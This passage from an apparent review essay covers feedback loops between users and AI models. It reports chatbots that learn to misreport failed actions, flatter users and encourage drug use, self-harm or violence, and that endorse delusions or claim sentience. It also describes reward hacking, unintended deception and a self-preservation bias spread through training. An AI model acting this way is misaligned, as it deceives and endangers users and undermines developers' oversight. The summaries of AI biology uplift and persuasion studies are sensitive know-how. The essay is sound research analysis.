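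Developers can restore some of it. Köbis and colleagues added different warnings to the instructions given to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. General reminders about honesty worked well on GPT-4 but much less well on the other three models, and a developer can't write a specific ban for every dishonest task users might think of. All four models are now old, so current models may refuse more or less often.

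Other experiments don't support the broader idea that delegating to AI makes people selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation increased cooperation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, though it also cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were about equally generous to a partner whether the partner had chosen to let a language model decide or the model had taken over at random. The findings of Köbis and colleagues apply more narrowly, to tasks that pay people for lying.

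### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can't let participants practise making a weapon, so they test dangerous abilities on safer tasks that need similar skills. The largest public trial of this kind is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so filtering can't explain a weak result.

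The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the low rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore gives no clear evidence that AI helped novices complete the sequence, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

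Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1 and values below it, so AI may have had no effect or made people less successful. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86 per cent.

The clearest difference was in growing living cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. Because 55 per cent succeeded without AI, no help could have multiplied the success rate on this task by more than about 1.8. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, participants with AI were also more likely to reach the step.

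These partial gains support the argument in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for a single yes-or-no effect. A description can reveal progress that a final success rate misses. But researchers still need statistical tests to judge whether a pattern could be due to chance, especially if they look for it after a disappointing main result.

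### Why tests on a screen gave larger gains

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices gained much more from AI on work done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience worked on longer problems. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or about 3.5-fold. The 4.16-fold gain reported in the study is a ratio of odds. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

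Effective capability helps to explain the gap between the two studies. The on-screen problems mostly required information and reasoning, which a language model can supply. The laboratory tasks also required manual skill and the ability to see when something had gone wrong. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models also often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and a novice may not know enough to notice.

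Novices may also fail to use information a model could give them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. Novices could therefore gain more from the same models as people learn to use them or as developers make them easier to use.

Neither study estimates how likely a real attack is. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain, so their trial measured the effect of AI on people who already had both. It also can't set an upper limit on how much later models could help. It does show that a high score on a written test is weak evidence of success in the laboratory.

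### Persuading other people

Persuasion requires no laboratory, and a language model can conduct an entire text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a neutral chat on another subject did.

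| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The study compared AI with people and did not test people working with AI. But someone who hands the whole conversation to an AI would get the AI's result regardless of their own skill. An ordinary participant would gain 8.2 points this way and an elite debater 4.6, so AI would help the least persuasive people most.

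People who studied the AI's technique gained very little of this ability. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by 1 point, which was not statistically significant. A person who loses access to the AI would therefore probably lose most of the advantage, so controls on access are more useful than they would be if people could learn the technique.

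The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to move opinions further, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People were also poor at recognising their partner's false claims. A dishonest persuader therefore loses little persuasive power by letting the AI make things up.

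In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. A fraudster could use the same skill, but the experiment involved a real charity and very little money, so people might be more careful with their savings.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift due to human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This limits how much a single conversation can change someone's views, but it protects people less against fraud, because a victim has to agree only once.

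A persuader's intent can also affect the methods an AI system uses. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 per cent of its replies in conversations about public policy contained one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent of its replies in those conversations still did. As with the dial in the die-roll game, people didn't have to ask for questionable methods to get them.

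Manipulating people more often didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, the version explicitly told to manipulate had no significantly different effect on beliefs or behaviour from the other version, though both changed beliefs more than static information cards did. In finance and health, the explicit instructions made the model more effective on some measures. Someone with worse intentions can therefore make the model more manipulative without always doing more harm.

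### Whether success leads people to attempt more

All of these experiments measured amplification in only one direction, and in the biology trial even that remains uncertain. In the die-roll game, people's instructions affected what the machine reported, but the researchers didn't track how the resulting profit affected later instructions. In the persuasion experiments, AI changed people's opinions but wasn't changed in return. Hong and colleagues chose their participants' tasks, so they couldn't measure whether early success would lead someone to choose a more dangerous project.

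A few results suggest how people might react, but they are mixed. After doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent of participants in the later experiments by Köbis and colleagues said they would prefer to do it themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. In the biology trial, people with AI started more tasks, which could mean that AI encourages attempts. However, their belief that it was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

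Confidence may matter as much as ability. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were more confident with AI than without it, but even when they said they were completely certain, they scored only about 45 per cent on average. An overconfident novice might attempt something they can't do, and could then be discouraged by failure or cause an accident.

People's choices could also affect which AI systems companies offer. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose between agents after seeing the agents' past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If companies responded to this demand by selling more compliant agents, later customers would find it easier to cheat. The experiment did not test how companies would respond.

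*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a complete feedback loop in which the AI behaves well. People in the model choose AI agents to deal with others on their behalf. Moral agents at first increase cooperation, but they also change how well people with cooperative preferences do compared with everyone else. Those preferences can then become rarer in the population, which reduces demand for moral agents. No individual in the model becomes less moral, so an experiment that followed the same people for a few weeks would not detect the effect.

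Researchers could test for a faster loop by extending the die-roll game. Participants would set the dial, see what the program reported and how much they earned, and then set the dial again for the next ten rolls. The program would once cheat by 10 cents more than a randomly chosen group had asked. If those participants then asked for 6 cents more cheating than the others, the loop gain would be 0.6 and the effect would fade. If they asked for 12 cents more, the gain would be 1.2, and cheating would grow until it reached the maximum of 25 cents. Another group would receive the extra 10 cents as a gift, to check whether people were responding to the successful cheating or just to the money.

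A similar test of ability could use harmless laboratory tasks. After each task, participants would choose whether to continue, how hard the next task should be and how much of it to leave to the AI. If people who had succeeded with AI chose harder tasks than people who had succeeded equally often without it, AI would be leading people to attempt harder tasks as well as increasing what they could do.

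## How users' approval and writing change AI models

Chatbot developers train models on what people prefer, so users' taste for flattery or convenient lies can affect the next model. Participants in the die-roll experiments preferred agents that had already cheated, although nobody trained a new agent on their choices.

### From a rating to a reward

Training on human feedback usually takes three steps, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee explain in *Alignment Tampering* (2026).

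1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and raters are more likely to prefer an answer with a higher score.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

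This process can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in half of its answers, and raters choose the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. In the usual formula for the second step, the gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the third step then finds the best balance between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.405/w), where w is the weight of the penalty. With w = 1, the chatbot will flatter in 60 per cent of its answers. With w = 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and it will flatter in 98 per cent. Chandra and colleagues fixed the rate of flattery in their simulations, but in a real chatbot it depends partly on training choices such as the value of w.

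Raters can also only reward what they notice at the time. Someone who asks about a plan to open a restaurant can rate an encouraging answer immediately, but may not learn for years whether the plan was sound. The rating doesn't record why the person liked the answer, so it doesn't distinguish good advice from pleasant advice. Developers can add other signals, such as checks of whether an answer is correct. The more weight approval gets relative to these signals, the more the model learns to please people instead of helping them.

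### Manipulating the users who reward it

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how harmful the results could be. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had other language models play users who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these ratings and used the new version in the next round.

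In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds.

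Real users would rarely all reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2 per cent did, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from background details in the conversation, which usually suggested that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but other differences between the two groups worked too.

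The other 98 per cent of users dampen the effect only if the chatbot cannot tell the two groups apart. If 20 of 1,000 users would like the encouragement and 980 would not, a chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would do better to avoid it. One that can distinguish the groups can please all 1,000 by encouraging only the 20. The majority's disapproval then does not protect the minority, and the average rating is excellent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2 per cent of users who liked the encouragement.

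The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little in the conversations about harmful urges, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from making one, which is harder to detect.

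Because the researchers decided what their simulated users would reward, the experiment doesn't show how many real people would give such ratings. In most settings, the chatbot's behavior also didn't change the users' tastes. In one setting that came closer to a complete loop, undecided users asked whether to try something harmful. The chatbot's advice affected what they did, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it shows how a system could be rewarded for changing people.

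### Biased users and a less honest model

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of feedback could also make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. GPT-4o-mini played people seeking help from an AI therapist. "Biased" users wanted support for a harmful choice, such as going back to heavy drinking, while the others wanted help avoiding it. Every user rated the chatbot's answers, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. In a second version, they also trained it to avoid answers like those in the 10,000 lowest-rated ones.

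They then measured how often the model's final answer contradicted a belief stated in its reasoning. When asked for an advertising plan in one test case, the model reasoned that misleading advertisements were unethical but then recommended them.

| Share of biased users | Deception rate, trained on best-rated conversations | Deception rate, also trained against worst-rated ones |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 26.9% |
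| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that 10 per cent of biased users was enough to make the model more deceptive. The table supports this only weakly. Training with no biased users already raised the rate of deception by 1 point, so the biased users account for about 3 points, and the rate was lower when their share was doubled to 20 per cent. Differences this small may be noise. The first version gives more convincing evidence, as the rate was almost 9 points higher when all users were biased than when none were. On a separate honesty test, scores fell by about 3 points in one version and 7 in the other with just 5 per cent of biased users.

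The result matters because the model was trained on therapy conversations and tested on other topics. It resembles emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly more generally. If feedback from real users has the same effect, users who want to hear that another drink is fine could make a chatbot less honest with someone who asks about advertising. But all the users in the study were simulated, and they didn't change in response to the trained model.

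### A model that affects its own ratings

Raters can reinforce a bias they don't share, because they choose among answers the model wrote. To demonstrate this, Hahm and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't. The link was strongest when the prompt contained the phrase "can you". They then gave the model ordinary preference training, with GPT-4.1 as the rater.

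When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time. But in 41 per cent of the pairs in the training data, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1 per cent only the rejected one did. A survey of human raters found nearly the same imbalance (36 and 1 per cent). After training, the share of answers containing "AI" had risen from 19 per cent to 100 per cent.

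The same thing happened with more worrying biases. Hahm and colleagues linked good answers to sexism, promotion of Tesla or an AI system's desire to preserve itself. They had the model write up to 16 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. The more answers the model wrote, the more often the selected one was biased. When they made the biased and unbiased answers equally good, the "AI" keyword no longer spread.

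In this kind of loop, the model influences people's choices and those choices change the model, but people's tastes stay the same. Repeating the process with fresh ratings eventually suppressed the bias, but by the fifth round the answers were also improving more slowly, because the bias and the quality were hard to separate. Training two ordinary models on the ratings also raised the share of answers with the word, from 10 to 21 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other.

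The main weakness is that Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality. They leave open whether such links arise in normal training. A developer could look for them by checking what the answers raters prefer have in common besides quality, but would first have to think of the right feature to check.

### GPT-4o and its users

The best-documented case outside the laboratory concerns GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model. OpenAI updated it on 24 and 25 April 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* mentioned changes to how the model saved memories and solved science problems. Users soon found that the model flattered them, and according to OpenAI it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

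OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the GPT‑4o update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much each change contributed.

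Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company then trained its next model, GPT-5, against sycophancy by scoring answers for flattery and using the score as part of the reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In early tests with real traffic, the share of answers that were sycophantic fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying ones. These are OpenAI's own figures,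 and a model can be expected to do well on a measure close to the one it was trained on. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, grants that subtler flattery is an improvement for now, but warns that in the longer term, training against visible flattery will produce flattery that users don't notice.

When GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Complaints filled OpenAI's Reddit Q&A the next day, and TechRadar's *'We hear you'* described the loss of GPT-4o as the session's biggest recurring theme. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In a post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, another user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that some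 users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

OpenAI relented almost immediately. During the session, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that every paying user could select it again by 12 August. Altman also admitted in a post that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits (quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

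GPT-4o remained available for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Some business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In its January announcement, OpenAI said that the users who had wanted GPT-4o back liked its warmth and conversational style, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Both models gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm.

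In April, approval clearly fed back into the product, since ratings helped train the update and testers' enthusiasm helped get it released. Feedback also helped reverse the change, because users' reactions were among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. The episode took less than a week, so the flattering version had little time to change what people would reward in future.

The August campaign comes closer to a complete loop. People had used GPT-4o for months, some had become attached to it, and their demands brought it back and influenced later models. But they may have liked warm conversation before they used GPT-4o. Warmth is also different from sycophancy, and the announcement included no sycophancy scores for the models that this feedback shaped. Evidence of a complete loop would have to show that using GPT-4o changed how people rated answers, and that their new ratings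 made a later model more sycophantic.

Users' preferences still affect ChatGPT in less dramatic ways. GPT-5 uses software to choose which model answers a question, and OpenAI trained that software partly on users' preferences and on when they switched models. In January 2026, the company reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. Feedback can also make a chatbot less manipulative. In March, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3's tone so that it ended fewer answers with teasers such as "You'll never believe…"

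### Writing about dangerous AI

People also influence models through the text they publish, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. If a model learns from such text that AI systems deceive people, it may deceive people too when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AI systems in one model's invented documents behaved badly, while those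 in the other's considered behaving badly and decided against it.

In the test, each model read about situations such as designing a successor and chose between a safe action and a misaligned one. The researchers had invented documents about the situations in the first set of questions, but not about those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
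|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Adding stories of badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices by 6 points in the situations the stories covered but did not raise them in new situations. Because each question had two options, a model that guessed would also choose the misaligned one about half the time. The extra stories may therefore have weakened the model's preference for the safe action without making it prefer the harmful one.

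Removing text about AI made a larger difference, and this comparison comes closest to testing how people's actual writing affects models. But the filter removed about 9 per cent of the main training text, including neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss of warnings and horror stories alone. The filtered model may also have avoided misaligned choices because it had learned too little about AI to recognise why an AI might make them.

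Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to act as assistants and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. After this training, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time in situations covered by the documents, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. One possible explanation is that a model has to recognise bad behaviour before training can discourage it. But when the researchers added the documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

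These models are far smaller than current commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting safely over a long task. Training was also too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance.

Writing about dangerous AI may make models worse, but this would create a feedback loop only if badly behaved models also led people to write more about dangerous AI. That seems plausible, since journalists and researchers report on AI systems that deceive people, but Tice and colleagues tested only the effect of text on models. Their results give safety researchers little reason to stop publishing, because developers can add examples of good behaviour to training data. This worked better than removing text about AI and lowered average scores on general ability tests by only 2 to 4 points.

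### Personas that users pass on

Some users may help a chatbot's persona spread. Since 2025, people on internet forums have described chatbots that adopted a lasting persona, often with a name and a spiritual message. Some have posted prompts or transcripts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chats. If a persona encouraged its user to post such a prompt, and the prompt produced the same persona in someone else's chat, the persona could spread without anyone retraining the model.

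The evidence for this is very weak. It consists mainly of anecdotes and striking posts, which don't show how many users are involved or how often a copied prompt works. A post rarely shows whether the chatbot or the user first suggested sharing it. Similar personas could also appear without copying, because people who talk to the same model about the same subjects may get similar answers. The campaign for GPT-4o shows that users will defend a model they like, but the posts journalists quoted expressed the users' own attachment and didn't suggest that the model had asked for help.

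It is even less certain that such posts could affect future models through their training data. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of invented documents to the main training text. At 1,000 tokens per post, users would need to write about 5 million posts to match that. When documents were added only late in training, about 500 million tokens, equivalent to half a million posts, had a large effect. However, a developer would have to include those posts in the smaller, more carefully chosen text used at that stage.

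## Chat records and clinical reports of users drawn into delusion

Some people who talked to chatbots for weeks came to believe they had discovered new laws of physics or woken a conscious machine. Simulations can show that such a delusional spiral is possible, while chat records and clinical reports show what real people and chatbots wrote to each other. But researchers usually see this evidence only after someone has become unwell, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

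### Two accounts of the mechanism

Dohnány and colleagues call the process in the lunch conversation bidirectional belief amplification. It happens partly because users give extra weight to evidence that agrees with what they already believe. The belief that grows stronger may be a suspicion about colleagues or a belief that the chatbot is a friend who understands. A user who sees the chatbot this way may spend less time with people who would disagree.

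In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) concentrate on the chatbot's role in what they call an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one. They propose that sycophancy works together with two other features of chatbots. These are linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot copies the user's way of writing, and hyperpersonalised generation, in which it builds new content from the user's history and ideas. In a case from press reports, a man asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis, and claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. Sycophancy alone could have confirmed his belief that the receipt meant something, but the personal details connected that meaning to his own life.

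The two accounts are compatible but lead to different predictions. If Dohnány and colleagues are right, each party's messages should affect the other's next ones, even in a chat without personal details or memory. The effect should also be stronger in people who are isolated and in people who form firm beliefs on little evidence, as many people with psychosis do. On Augustin and colleagues' account, a chatbot that stopped flattering users would remain risky if it still mirrored and personalised. They present this as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by switching the features off one at a time. The five-day experiment at Google DeepMind came close to such a test for personalisation, and found that personalising the chatbot did not strengthen most of its effects. However, the participants had no known tendency to delusion and chatted for at most 20 minutes a day.

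### Nineteen chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some volunteered through a public call, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. One participant died by suicide. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o about 81 per cent of the time.

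The researchers left out chat histories that showed no sign of delusion. The study can therefore describe what happens in a spiral, but it can't show how common spirals are or how they differ from other long conversations. A few people also dominate the data, with one participant accounting for 31 per cent of the messages.

After reading samples of the logs, the team wrote 28 codes, each for one feature of a message, such as a claim to be sentient or an attempt to discourage self-harm. Google's Gemini 3 Flash applied the codes to every message. Seven of the researchers then checked a sample of 560 messages, with three people judging each one. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement with one another was 0.61, and the model's agreement with the majority was 0.57. Some codes were much more reliable than others.

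| Feature of the chatbot's message | Average share of a participant's chatbot messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
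| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figures for sentience and romance are fairly trustworthy, but the figure for grand significance is not. If human raters would confirm only 4 in every 13 flagged messages, the true share is nearer 12 per cent. Still, the pattern is easy to find in the logs. For example, when one user remarked that an AI might be unable to feel stillness, the chatbot called the thought "a huge potential angle" for AI research and philosophy.

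Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages in one part of their paper and more than 80 per cent in another. Both figures are high, but the category includes restating what the user said, which any attentive listener does. The study also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without harm. Cheng and colleagues found plenty of flattery in answers to everyday questions, so flattery alone doesn't explain why these 19 people spiralled into delusion when most users do not.

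Two of the researchers read every user message that the software flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. After the messages about self-harm, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings 66 per cent of the time and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56 per cent of the time. In about 10 per cent of cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

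The replies to talk of violence look worse. The chatbot discouraged violence in 17 per cent of cases and encouraged it in 33 per cent, although another passage in the paper gives 17 per cent for encouragement. Both figures are unreliable, because only two participants sent more than four violent messages each, and human raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 replies that the software flagged as facilitating violence in the validation sample. If the same proportion of the 33 per cent were correct, the true figure would be about 10 per cent. Even one such reply can matter, though. In one quoted exchange, a user threatened to kill people at an AI company, and the chatbot described revenge as something he could still take later.

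### Which messages come before long conversations

A feedback loop has more chances to grow in a longer conversation. Moore and colleagues compared how many messages followed a message with a particular feature and how many followed one without it, at the same relative position in the conversation. Conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after either party expressed romantic interest, and for more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

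These results are weaker evidence about which came first than they appear to be. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 messages after it, while one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore mostly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romance may prolong a conversation, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have more time to become romantic. A better test would compare conversations by the same user that reached, say, 50 messages, and check whether those with a romantic message in the first 50 went on longer than those without one.

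Shorter sequences give somewhat better evidence that the chatbot responded to the user. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual odds. Some of this reflects the subject of the conversation, because a chatbot is unlikely to express romantic interest while helping with a spreadsheet.

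One participant's history contains something close to a complete loop. The user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the developer's safeguards, and the chatbot wrote one. The user pasted the text into several new conversations, revising it as they went, and the chatbot responded that it had caused "emergent behavior". Pasting the text changed what the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot's replies gave the user a reason to continue. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a loop can continue across conversations even without a memory feature.

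### Influence from one message to the next

Mehta and colleagues used the chat histories of the same 19 people to estimate how much each delusional message changed the odds of another. Their model separates the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and each party's influence on its own later messages.

Users had the strongest immediate influence. On the statistical model's scale, a user's delusional message affected the chatbot about four and a half times as strongly as a chatbot's delusional message affected the user. But the user's influence faded quickly, and after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the user was stronger. The largest influence overall was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which took about two and a half of the chatbot's turns to halve. For roughly a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier messages had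 raised the odds that it would endorse a delusion more than sevenfold.

The two accounts of the mechanism deal mainly with how the chatbot responds to the user, and this result adds the effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies. Once a chatbot has written that someone has supernatural powers, that sentence becomes part of the text it uses to generate its next reply, so it may repeat the claim even if the user has begun to doubt it. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

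The study comes closer than any other to showing a closed loop in real users, but it doesn't establish that the loop gain was above 1. The labels also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, so they wouldn't capture growing conviction in a user who wrote the same sentence every day.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI has reported that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people.

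The number is large enough to worry about, but it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some users would be psychotic or manic in any week with or without a chatbot. OpenAI produced the figure by automated analysis, and even a small error rate can distort an estimate of a rare condition. If the software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms. It may also miss people who are ill but never mention it to a chatbot.

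In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for the potential to distort a user's view of reality, values or actions. In the most severe cases of distorted reality, Claude confirmed delusions. According to the summary by Augustin and colleagues, the main cause was sycophantic agreement, followed by false precision, in which the chatbot gives exact details about things nobody could know. Users built on the beliefs Claude had endorsed and came back for more endorsement, but rarely asked it to check whether a belief was true. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would people who were already convinced and went looking for support.

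Anthropic later sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026. Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* reports that Claude was most often sycophantic when people asked for relationship advice. For instance, it agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and it helped users read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness. Probably few of these users were delusional, but Claude accepted one person's account, as chatbots do in cases of delusion.

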